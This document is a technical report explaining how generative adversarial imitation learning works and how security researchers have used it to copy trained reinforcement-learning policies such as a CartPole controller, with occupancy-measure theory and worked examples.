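# Generative adversarial imitation learning as a way to copy a trained reinforcement learning policy from its behaviour

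## Policies, demonstrations and what a copier can observe

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a method for training one artificial agent to behave like another, using recordings of the other agent's behaviour. A classifier learns to tell the two agents' behaviour apart, and the new agent learns to make the classifier fail. Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* as a way to learn tasks from demonstrations. Security researchers later applied it to cases where an outsider wants to copy an agent that its owner trained at some expense, and can watch that agent work.

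From here on, the *target* is the agent whose behaviour someone wants to reproduce (papers usually call it the expert or the victim). The *copier* is whoever reproduces that behaviour, with or without permission.

### Reinforcement learning on a cart and a pole

The agents being copied are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A small task called CartPole shows all the parts of reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that slides along a frictionless track, and the program has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart.

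The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation gives the rules. The *state* is the information available at a given moment, here four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two *actions* are pushes of fixed force to the left or right. After each push, the simulator computes the next state and gives a *reward* of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps the episode lasted. On the older version, Ho and Ermon measured an average return of 18.64 for random pushing and 200, the maximum, for a trained policy.

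Most algorithms also *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, the value Ho and Ermon used in training, a reward 100 steps away counts about 61% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end and gives more weight to rewards that come sooner.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network. Ho and Ermon used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Their CartPole policy took four numbers as input, output two probabilities, and had roughly 10,800 adjustable weights. Running a policy in the environment (a *rollout*) produces a sequence of states and actions called a *trajectory*, which a copier collects.

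How a policy chooses an action depends on the algorithm that trained it. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return from each action and always takes the one with the highest estimate, so it always takes the same action in the same state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) train a network that outputs action probabilities, and the policy samples an action from them. Observing one action in a state therefore shows what a DQN policy will always do there, but gives only one sample from the probabilities of a PPO or A2C policy.

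### Why anyone would want a copy

A CartPole policy isn't worth stealing, because anyone can train one, but a policy for a harder task may be. Ho and Ermon allowed their imitators 1.5 million simulated steps on CartPole and 75 million on a walking humanoid, and reported that training the original policies from rewards had taken a comparable number.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out that searching for a good architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than training the final model. They were writing about supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, but the point probably holds at least as well for policies, because the owner of a policy may also have to build a simulator, find a reward that produces the wanted behaviour, and test the result before deploying it. A copier who uses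 GAIL saves on reward design and failed attempts, but still needs about as much simulated practice as the original training took.

Copiers may also have motives other than saving money. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance, where the copier wants to study the target's weaknesses in order to attack it. A copy lets someone who could only watch the original policy inspect a full set of weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, adds that the holder of a copy can analyse it offline or retrain it for harmful purposes, outside any access controls and usage limits the owner had imposed. A deployed robot is hard to hide, and *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) starts from the observation that outsiders can clone its policy without the owner's consent.

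### What counts as a copy

*Model extraction* means building a working copy of a model from its inputs and outputs alone. The aim is a copy that behaves like the original, because recovering the exact weights is generally impossible. Jagielski and colleagues point out that, in a network built from the most common kind of unit, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by a positive number and divide the weights coming out by the same number without changing the network's behaviour. A copier who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell the two versions apart.

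That leaves two things a copy can get right, and the distinction, again from Jagielski and colleagues, runs through everything that follows. *Accuracy extraction* aims at a model that does the task as well as the target. *Fidelity extraction* aims at a model that makes the same choices as the target, mistakes included. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, carried both ideas over to policies. A copy is accurate if its expected return differs from the target's by no more than some tolerance δ. It is faithful if, given the same states, the expected distance between its action distribution and the target's is no more than a tolerance ξ. They measured that distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. (In words they let an accurate copy exceed the target's performance. Their formula,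 an absolute difference, does not.)

In CartPole, a copy can match the target's return without matching its actions. Suppose both keep the pole up for all 500 steps, but the target lets the cart drift well to the right while the copy stays near the centre. Both have a return of 500, so the copy is perfectly accurate, yet in many states the two push in opposite directions. When the target is imperfect, the goals of copying it faithfully and performing well conflict. If the target drops the pole after certain starts, a faithful copy has to drop it too, whereas a copier who only wants a good cart balancer would prefer a copy that keeps it up.

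Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. When Jagielski and colleagues extracted a small image classifier, their copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. The problem is worse for policies, because a competent policy avoids states that lead to failure. A good CartPole target almost never has its pole at 11 degrees, so recordings of it contain almost no information about what it would do there. That gap is acceptable to someone who wants a usable product, but not to someone who plans to push the target into strange states.

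### What the copier can see and do

How good a copy can get depends on the copier's access, which comes in three kinds.

With *observation access*, the copier watches and records the target's behaviour but doesn't choose which states come up. With *query access*, the copier picks a state, possibly one that would never arise in normal use, and finds out what the target would do in it. Users of a policy offered as an online service may have this access. Buyers of a robot mostly don't, although they can still arrange its surroundings. With *environment access*, the copier can run their own policy in the same environment, or in a good enough simulator, and see where its actions lead. This doesn't involve the target, so the target's owner often can't withhold it. For example, anyone can download CartPole, although the owner may be the only one with access to a particular warehouse and its traffic.

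*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts imitation methods along these lines, by what they need beyond recordings of the target. Some need nothing more and run entirely offline. Others, including GAIL, need access to the environment but no queries to the target. The most demanding methods need both, because they query the target for the action it would have taken in states that the learner's own policy has reached.

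Within each kind of access, it matters how much of the target's output the copier sees. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a car at a crossroads. In imitation learning, the copier normally sees only the choice, "turn right", whereas in knowledge distillation, a related technique for training one network on another's outputs, it sees the full set of probabilities, such as 80% right and 20% left. A copier without those probabilities can estimate them by querying the same state repeatedly, but this requires query access, since a copier that only watches CartPole will hardly ever see exactly the same four state values twice.

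A copier who also sees the rewards can use ordinary reinforcement learning, with the target's behaviour as a starting point, and can check whether the copy performs as well as the original. The reward in CartPole is obvious to any onlooker, but in driving it could be a weighted sum of a dozen quantities that only the owner knows. Results that relied on visible rewards or unrestricted queries are therefore weak evidence of what an outsider with a video camera could copy, and reported success rates can be interpreted only alongside the access the copier had.

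### The techniques behind GAIL

*Behavioural cloning* is the obvious way to copy a policy. The copier uses the recordings to train a network to predict the target's action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no environment. Its known weakness is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the copy into a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another.

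*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the target's behaviour beats the alternatives, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward to obtain a policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a search for "why" the target acts as it does, whereas cloning is concerned with "how". For CartPole, the method might recover something like a penalty for a leaning pole. A policy trained on that reward could perhaps cope with a longer pole, for which the target's recorded pushes would be a poor guide. Because the reward ranks whole trajectories, compounding error is not an issue. However, many of these algorithms need a lot of computation, because they solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon objected that all this computation produces a reward when the goal is a policy.

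*Generative adversarial networks*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, are best known for producing images. One network, the generator, makes images. Another, the discriminator, receives both real and generated images and learns to output the probability that a given image is real. The generator changes so that its images score higher, the discriminator retrains on the better fakes, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can only guess, without anyone having to specify what makes an image look real. Ho and Ermon applied this method to behaviour. The copier's policy is the generator, the target's recordings are the real data, and the discriminator's output replaces the missing reward. If the copy keeps pushing left when the cart is already far to the left, and the target never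 does, the discriminator learns to detect the difference and the copy receives less reward for that push.

### From demonstrations to extraction

Ho and Ermon trained policies by reinforcement learning on nine simulated control tasks, including CartPole, and gave GAIL recordings of those policies instead of human demonstrations. GAIL was therefore copying trained policies from its first paper. The conditions were fairly strict because the learner got a fixed set of trajectories, could not query the target for more, and saw no rewards. Security researchers later used this kind of copying for a different purpose.

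Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, made the connection between imitation and theft explicit. They used a different algorithm, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, which first trains a network on recorded behaviour and then lets it carry on learning from its own experience. They wanted the copy chiefly as a tool for attacking the original. Their copier sees every reward and has a replica of the environment, but it learns about the target only from "passive (i.e., non-interfering) observations". This is a weaker and more realistic form of access than the one given in later surveys. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both describe the attack as querying the target iteratively.

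Chen and colleagues then used GAIL as an extraction attack, in a paper that they circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. Their copier first guesses which algorithm trained the target and then runs GAIL with a generator of the same family. Behzadan and Hsu's paper had come out in June 2019, although Chen and colleagues call theirs the first model extraction attack against deep reinforcement learning. They cite another 2019 paper by the same pair, on watermarking policies, but not that one. Unlike Behzadan and Hsu, they used GAIL, guessed the target's training algorithm, and directly measured how closely the copy's actions matched the target's.

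| | Ho and Ermon | Behzadan and Hsu | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier chooses the target's states | No | No | No in the threat model, yes in the proof |
| Copier runs policies in the environment | Yes | Yes, in a replica | Yes |
| Copier sees rewards | No | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| Copier sees action probabilities | No | No | No |

The entries for Chen and colleagues are mixed because their proof and procedure require more access than their threat model describes. The threat model lets the copier operate the target in its normal environment "without manipulating the states", but in the proof that extraction reduces to imitation learning, the copier selects random states and feeds them to the target, which is query access. Rewards are not listed among the things the copier may observe, but the procedure trains the copier's own policies on rewards in the same environment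 and repeats GAIL until the copy's return matches the target's. The copier would therefore have to be able to compute rewards to follow the procedure as written.

The field has stayed small. In 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning as limited and discussed only one besides these two, a query-based method called Stealthy Imitation.

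## Why matching visited states and actions copies a policy

Ho and Ermon built GAIL on a theorem showing that if the copy's state-action pairs are indistinguishable from the target's, the copy follows the target's policy in every state the target visits. This isn't obvious, because GAIL's classifier compares the two sets of pairs as a whole rather than state by state. A policy's actions also determine which states it reaches next, so changing one action shifts the proportions of pairs in other states.

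### The occupancy measure

A policy's *occupancy measure* gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

where P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step t and takes action a there, and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so ρ is an ordinary probability distribution. Ho and Ermon leave that factor out, which makes every value 1/(1 − γ) times larger and doesn't affect the argument.

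This example uses a task with two states, s1 and s2. Every episode starts in s1, where "move" leads to s2 and "stay" leads back to s1. The target policy always stays in s2, where staying is the only action available for now. The discount factor is 0.9. In s1, the target moves with probability 0.8, and a poor first copy moves with probability 0.5.

The target is still in s1 at step t only if it has stayed t times in a row, which has probability 0.2^t. Its discounted visits to s1 therefore sum to 1 + 0.18 + 0.18² + … = 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.2195. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.1220, the share of its discounted time that the target spends in s1. It moves in 0.8 of that time and stays in 0.2, and it spends the rest of its discounted time in s2. For the copy, the series sums to 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.8182, so its share in s1 is 0.1818, split equally between the two actions.

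| | s1, move | s1, stay | s2, stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.0976 | 0.0244 | 0.8780 |
| First copy | 0.0909 | 0.0909 | 0.8182 |

The occupancy measure ρ determines the expected return under any reward that depends on state and action, because that return is the average reward under ρ divided by 1 − γ. If each step in s2 earns 1 and each step in s1 earns 0, the target's return is 8.78 and the copy's is 8.18. A copy with exactly the target's occupancy measure would have the same return as the target under every such reward, including ones the copier has never seen. A near match limits how far the copy's return can fall short. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) note in *Matching Multiple Experts* that, with rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two measures, divided by 1 − γ. Here the differences sum to 0.133, so the shortfall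 is at most 1.33.

The two policies differ by 0.3 in the only state that offers a choice, but their occupancy measures are fairly similar because both policies soon leave s1. The occupancy measure weights a disagreement by the time spent in the state where it occurs. A close match is therefore much less useful to a copier who wants fidelity in rare states than to one who wants accuracy.

### Recovering the policy by division

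To get the policy back, divide the occupancy of each action by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a' ρ(s, a')

For the target in s1 this gives 0.0976 / (0.0976 + 0.0244) = 0.8, and for the copy 0.0909 / 0.1818 = 0.5.

Only some distributions over state-action pairs are the occupancy measure of a policy. A policy can reach a state only by starting there or by taking an action that leads there, so the state's total occupancy must equal (1 − γ) times its starting probability plus γ times the occupancy flowing in from all pairs that lead to it. For the target, this sum in s1 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0244 = 0.122, which matches its total occupancy there. The made-up distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) fails because it puts 0.6 in s1, where the sum is only 0.37.

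In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved that any non-negative values satisfying these flow conditions are the occupancy measure of the policy obtained by dividing each state-action value by the total for its state. Their proof fixes a policy and treats its occupancies as the unknowns in a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair. Because γ is below 1, the diagonal entry in each column of the system's matrix is larger in absolute value than the other entries combined, so the matrix is invertible and the system has exactly one solution. Ho and Ermon restate the theorem as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and valid occupancy measures.

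That restatement is slightly too strong, because division fails in a state with zero occupancy. Suppose the target never leaves s1, so that its measure is (0, 1, 0), and give s2 a second action. Any behaviour in s2 is then compatible with the measure, and the formula gives 0/0. Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, avoid the problem by assuming that episodes can start in any state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) assigns equal probability to every action wherever the denominator is zero, a convention that carries no information about the target. Bergerault and colleagues prove the weaker claim that two policies with the same occupancy measure visit the same states and act identically in them. The policies may differ in any way in other states, and observing the target for longer does not reveal those differences.

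The theorem also applies only to policies that depend on the current state alone. Suppose the target flips a coin before each episode, and then either moves at once or never moves. Its measure is the average of (0.1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0), which is (0.05, 0.5, 0.45), and division gives a policy that moves with probability 1/11 at every step. Syed and colleagues use this construction to replace mixtures of policies with a single policy that has the same return. But the single policy can behave differently from the target even though their occupancy measures are identical. Here the target never leaves s1 in half its episodes, while the copy almost surely leaves eventually in all of them.

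### From inferred costs to matched occupancies

Ho and Ermon arrived at occupancy matching through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and start from a version called *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the cost function c that solves

max_c [ min_π ( E_π[c] − H(π) ) − E_target[c] ]

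Here E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost of policy π. The inner minimisation uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy under cost c. The outer maximisation selects a cost under which the target does as well as possible relative to that policy.

The causal entropy H(π) is the discounted sum, over an episode, of how unpredictable the policy's action is in each state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for maximising it. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and maximising entropy is a principled way to choose among them. The entropy bonus also lets the model treat a target's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so imperfect behaviour doesn't rule out every sensible reward. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on the information available to the policy at that point.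 Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories instead would favour actions with uncertain outcomes, and so bias the learner towards risk.

Suppose that in the two-state task, staying in s1 has a cost and everything else has zero cost. Without the entropy term, any positive cost makes "always move" the best policy, and a cost of zero makes all policies equally good, so no cost makes moving 80% of the time the only best policy. With the entropy term, the best policy moves half the time when the cost per stay is 0.62, and 80% of the time when it is 1.59.

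A copier could find the 1.59 by trial and error. They would set a cost, solve for the best policy, and compare how often it stays with how often the target stays. If it stays too often, they would raise the cost, and if it stays too rarely, they would lower it. They would stop when the two occupancies agree, so finding the cost also means matching the target's occupancy measure.

Ho and Ermon proved that this happens in general. Finding the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy equals the target's for every state-action pair is a constrained optimisation problem, in which each constraint has a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The costs that inverse reinforcement learning recovers are these multipliers. The trial procedure is known in optimisation as dual ascent.

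The general result has one more ingredient. Ho and Ermon allow the cost to be any function of state and action, and with that much freedom a finite recording is easy to overfit. They therefore subtract a penalty ψ(c) from the objective, where ψ is a convex function called the *cost regulariser*. Its *convex conjugate* is

ψ*(x) = max_c [ Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) − ψ(c) ]

Strictly, ψ* is a supremum, since the maximum may not be attained. If x is the copy's occupancy measure minus the target's, the sum is the extra cost that the copy incurs compared with the target. ψ* is then the largest extra cost that an adversary could impose on the copy by choosing c, after subtracting the penalty for that choice.

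With this notation, Ho and Ermon's central result is that running inverse reinforcement learning, and then reinforcement learning on the cost it finds, produces the policy that solves

min_π [ ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_target) − H(π) ]

This expression contains no cost function, so the copier can skip inferring one and directly train a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the target's, as measured by ψ*.

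In the proof, both procedures optimise the same function of ρ and c, −H(ρ) + Σ (ρ − ρ_target) · c − ψ(c). Inverse reinforcement learning maximises over c the value left after minimising over ρ, and reinforcement learning then finds the minimising ρ for the chosen c. Occupancy matching reverses the order. It maximises over c first, which turns the last two terms into ψ*, and then minimises over ρ. The order makes no difference because the function is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the valid occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. The proof uses occupancy measures because expected cost is linear in ρ but generally isn't convex in the policy's action probabilities. Since −H is strictly convex in ρ, there is only one minimiser, which by the uniqueness theorem belongs to one policy (with the same exception for unvisited states).

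### Why an exact match fails on a finite recording

A constant ψ puts no penalty on the choice of cost, so ψ* is infinite unless the two measures are equal. In the example, the first copy stays in s1 more often than the target, so an adversary could increase the difference in their total costs without limit by assigning a higher cost to each stay.

Matching the target's occupancy measure exactly would be ideal if the copier knew it, but the copier has only a finite recording. Suppose the recording contains three episodes of the two-state task. There is a 51% chance (0.8³) that the target moved at the first step in all three, which makes the recorded occupancy of staying in s1 zero. A copy that matches the recording exactly will then never stay in s1. Ho and Ermon point out that in large environments almost every state-action pair has zero recorded occupancy, so the copy has to avoid all of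 those pairs merely because the recording is short. In CartPole, where the state is four real numbers, the copy would have to hit exactly the recorded values. The computation is also infeasible, since it involves one constraint for every state-action pair.

Earlier apprenticeship learning methods avoided these problems by restricting the adversary to costs that are weighted combinations of a few hand-chosen features. In Ho and Ermon's framework, this is another choice of ψ, which is zero for the permitted costs and infinite for all others. This works with large state spaces, but the copy has to match the target only on the listed features. If the list for CartPole includes the pole's angle but not the cart's position, a copy that stays at the centre can count as a match for a target that drifts to the right. On Ant, a simulated walking task, both linear methods that Ho and Ermon tested did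 worse than random actions.

### The regulariser that gives GAIL

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that permits any pattern of costs but keeps the adversary's gain finite. Theirs requires the cost to be negative everywhere and sets the penalty to the expected value, over the target's own state-action pairs, of

g(c) = −c − log(1 − e^c)

The penalty grows without limit as the cost of a state-action pair that the target uses approaches zero, the upper limit. It is smallest at c = −log 2, about −0.69, and rises again as the cost falls below that. The penalty is averaged over the target's data, so it adapts to whichever target the copier has recorded.

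Substituting g into the definition of the conjugate takes one line. The term −ρ_target · c from the extra cost cancels against the −c in g, which leaves

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_target) = max_c Σ [ ρ_π · c + ρ_target · log(1 − e^c) ]

Now write c = log(1 − D), where D lies between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

max_D Σ [ ρ_target · log D + ρ_π · log(1 − D) ]

which is the standard objective for training a classifier whose output D(s, a) is the probability that a pair came from the target. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is the probability that the pair came from the copy.) The adversary choosing costs has become the discriminator of a generative adversarial network. A pair that looks typical of the target has D near 1 and therefore a very low cost, and the copy learns to seek out such pairs.

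The maximum has a familiar value. For the best possible discriminator, which outputs the target's share of the two occupancies at each pair, Gleave and Toyer give the classification loss as log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The expression above is that loss with its sign reversed, so up to a constant it measures the divergence between the two occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon define the divergence without the customary factor of one half, which absorbs the "twice", and state the objective of GAIL as

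min_π [ D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_target) − λ · H(π) ]

where λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of the entropy term. With λ = 0 and unlimited data, the objective has its minimum at a perfect match, where the divergence is zero.

In the two-state example, the divergence in its customary form is only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 0.693, even though the copy is off by 0.3 on the only decision in the task. With a divergence this small, the entropy term can outweigh it even at a small λ. The copy's causal entropy is 1.26 and the target's is 0.61, a difference of 0.65. Without the factor of one half, the divergence is about 0.022, so for any λ above roughly 0.033 the copy, which chooses at random, scores better on GAIL's objective than a perfect copy would. (Ho and Ermon omit the factor 1 − γ from the occupancies, which makes the divergence ten times larger and raises the threshold to about 0.33.) They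 set λ to zero on all their tasks except Reacher, a simulated arm, where they also tried 0.001 and 0.01.

With finite recordings of a continuous state space, a discriminator with unlimited freedom could assign every recorded pair to the target and everything else to the copy, and the divergence would stay at its maximum whatever the copy did. The method probably works in practice because the discriminator is a modest neural network, with the same hidden layers as the policy in Ho and Ermon's experiments, and tends to give similar outputs for similar pairs. A related difficulty arises early in training, when the copy and the target may visit largely different states. Zhu and colleagues warn that the discriminator then separates them so easily that its output gives the copy almost no direction for improvement. The divergence is 0.693 for any two distributions that don't overlap, however far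 apart they are.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one of many options. Ho and Ermon show in their appendix how to build a regulariser from any strictly decreasing convex classification loss. Each such regulariser yields a divergence from the same broad family, the f-divergences. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses f-divergences as a common framework for many later imitation methods.

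### Recordings with the wrong frequencies

The argument assumes that states appear in the recording about as often as the target visits them. Doko and colleagues show what can happen when this assumption fails. In their two-state task, the target always takes the same action but spends unequal time in the two states, while the recording contains one example from each. Behavioural cloning would copy the target correctly, since the recording pairs each state with its correct action. GAIL's objective, with λ = 0, is lowest for a policy that takes some wrong actions so that it visits the two states equally often, as in the recording.

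They found the same weakness in a 40-by-40 grid world when a randomly acting policy chose the states and the target supplied only the actions. More data did not reliably help the occupancy-matching methods, because it only made their estimates of the wrong frequencies more precise. For a copier with query access, the target's answers about hand-picked states are therefore not a substitute for rollouts. The copier in Chen and colleagues' proof feeds the target random states, so it would collect this kind of recording.

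Recording the states without the actions loses information too. *Learning from Observation*, a 2025 survey of imitation without recorded actions, cautions that matching state occupancies alone doesn't in general ensure similar behaviour. If two different actions lead to the same next state, it's impossible to tell from the states which one the target took.

### Several agents at once

A perfect match guarantees the target's return only while the copy's surroundings behave as they did before, and surroundings that include other agents may change. Suppose two delivery robots have settled into taking turns at a narrow door. Neither ever barges through, so no recording shows how the other would respond. A copy of one robot could match every recorded statistic and still give way to a robot that barges through every time.

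In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. The *Nash gap* of a set of policies is the most that any single agent could gain by such a change, so it measures how exploitable the policies are. Bergerault and colleagues asked when copying a group of agents in equilibrium produces another equilibrium. If the original agents visit every state and the copies match their state-action occupancies exactly, the Nash gap is zero. Adapting a 2024 result by Tang and colleagues, they prove that without full coverage, the gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, even when the occupancies match exactly. In the game they construct, the gap is at least 1/(1 − γ) − 1, which is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99.

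The copies in that game differ from the originals only in a state that neither group visits, but a single player who deviates can lead the game there. The players in the proof share one reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense, but the paper also sketches a version in which one player can get high rewards in the unvisited region. The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how common they are.

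Matching only states isn't enough, even when every state is visited. Bergerault and colleagues give a cooperative game with three states in which every policy visits all three. The copies match the state occupancies exactly but still have a Nash gap of at least (5/3)/(1 − γ).

This affects GAIL when it is extended to groups, as Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) did in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using one classifier per agent. Their theory is based on each copy's behaviour among the original agents, and it assumes a unique equilibrium. A copier who has only recordings can't place a copy among the originals, so their practical algorithm matches the occupancies of the whole group of copies to those of the whole group of originals. Bergerault and colleagues show that this kind of match is insufficient when some states go unvisited.

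A copier also can't easily check how exploitable the result is. For a given matching error, even computing the smallest Nash gap that the copies could have is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. This is true even when the copier knows all the rules and rewards. Bergerault and colleagues obtain a usable guarantee when each original agent's policy is the best response to anything the others might do. The Nash gap is then at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of agents and ε is the largest average error in any one agent's action probabilities, measured in the states that the originals visit. For two agents and a discount of 0.9, this bound is 400ε. The gap can't exceed 20 in their setting, so the bound is informative only for errors below 0.05.

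## Training the discriminator

GAIL trains a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish state-action pairs in the target's recordings from pairs in the copy's rollouts. It uses these samples directly and never calculates an occupancy measure. The copy learns about the target only through the discriminator's output, so training gives it no signal to correct a difference that the discriminator fails to detect.

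### A classification problem with two classes

The target's pairs stay the same throughout training. The copy's pairs keep changing, because the copier runs the latest version of the policy before each round of updates. For each update, the copier draws a batch with equal numbers from both sources. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, used 256 of each. The update then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*

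L = −E_target[log D(s, a)] − E_copy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where the two E's are averages over the two sets of pairs. The first term grows when D is low on a pair from the target, and the second when D is high on a pair from the copy.

The best possible output follows from a short calculation. A single pair contributes −ρ_target · log D − ρ_copy · log(1 − D) to the loss, and setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

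D(s, a) = ρ_target(s, a) / (ρ_target(s, a) + ρ_copy(s, a))

An output of 0.5 means that both policies produce the pair equally often, and 0.9 means that the target produces it nine times as often as the copy does. This holds only if each batch contains equal numbers of pairs from the two policies. With three copy pairs for every target pair, the output would be 0.25 even for a perfect copy.

Ho and Ermon label the classes the opposite way from this report, so the cost they write as log D is log(1 − D) here. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), most modern implementations have switched to labelling the target as 1.

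Chen and colleagues mix the two conventions. In the text, they define D as the probability that the target produced a sequence, and their loss for the copy is consistent with this because it rewards the copy for raising D. But minimising their discriminator loss makes D high on the copy's sequences. Implementing both equations as printed would therefore reward the copy for being easy to tell from the target. The error is probably only in the paper, not in their code, since they report copies whose actions closely match the target's.

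### What the loss hides in the two-state example

In the two-state task, the target moves out of s1 with probability 0.8 and the first copy with probability 0.5. The occupancies from the previous section give an ideal discriminator output of 0.518 for moving in s1, 0.212 for staying in s1, and 0.518 for staying in s2. The first and last are equal because the occupancy of s2 is nine times that of moving in s1 under either policy. GAIL's original reward, −log(1 − D), is then 0.729, 0.238 and 0.729. The copy's only mistake is staying in s1 too often, and it earns about a third as much for that as for anything else.

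That mistake barely affects the overall loss. Averaged over all pairs, the ideal discriminator has a loss of 0.682 and classifies only 53% of pairs correctly, while a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The gap between the two losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 from the previous section. Within s1, the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.051, but s1 takes up only 12% of the target's discounted time and 18% of the copy's. If both policies spent 1% of their discounted time there, the same disagreement would add only 0.0005 to the overall divergence.

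Implementations often make this worse by ignoring the discount on later steps when they sample. Orsini and colleagues, for instance, drew the copy's pairs uniformly from a buffer of past steps. In 1,000-step episodes, the target would spend an average of 1.25 steps in s1 and the first copy would spend 2, so s1 would supply at most 0.2% of the pairs and the divergence would fall to about 0.0001. A robot that chooses which door to leave by once, at the start of a long shift, is making this kind of rare decision. Anyone who wants a faithful copy therefore can't rely on the loss curve and has to compare the two policies' actions state by state.

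In principle, a copier who has only seen single actions can recover the target's action probabilities from a well-trained discriminator. At the optimum, D/(1 − D) is the ratio of the target's occupancy to the copy's. In s1, that ratio is 1.073 for moving and 0.268 for staying, so it is four times as high for moving. The copy chooses the two actions equally often, so the target must move four times as often as it stays, which gives the correct probability of 0.8 for moving. The estimate will be least reliable in rare states, where the discriminator has had few examples.

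### Turning the output into a reward

Besides −log(1 − D), common formulas for turning D into a reward are log D and the sum of the two, log D − log(1 − D). The sum comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017. With an ideal discriminator, this reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of the target's occupancy to the copy's, so it is zero wherever the two occupancies are equal.

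| Reward | s1, move | s1, stay | s2, stay | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.729 | 0.238 | 0.729 | Always positive |
| log D | −0.658 | −1.553 | −0.658 | Always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.071 | −1.316 | 0.071 | Either |

All three rewards rank the pairs in the same order, but they lead to different copies. If all episodes have the same length, −log(1 − D) minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the AIRL form minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from copy to target. Orsini and colleagues point out that the AIRL form penalises a copy much more for doing things the target never does than for leaving out things the target does. Someone who wants to copy the target's rare behaviours as well as its common ones might therefore prefer −log(1 − D).

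FAIRL, a variant with a theoretical justification, uses the reward −h · e^h, where h is the AIRL reward. It is meant to make the copy overshoot the target's behaviour at first and so cover all of it. In the two-state example, it gives a reward of 0.353 for staying in s1 and −0.076 for everything else, so the next policy update would make the copy's mistake worse. Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other forms and dropped it after their first round of experiments. They suspect the cause is the exponential, which can produce enormous values.

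*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to search for a formula. The model proposed 200 candidates over three hours, and each was used to train a copy in a small version of the game Space Invaders. The best candidate was 0.5 · sigmoid(h) · (tanh(h) + 1), which stays between 0 and 1. In that game, it cut the distance between the copy's trajectories and the target's by 20% compared with GAIL's formula, and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. It also did better on average in tasks not used in the search.

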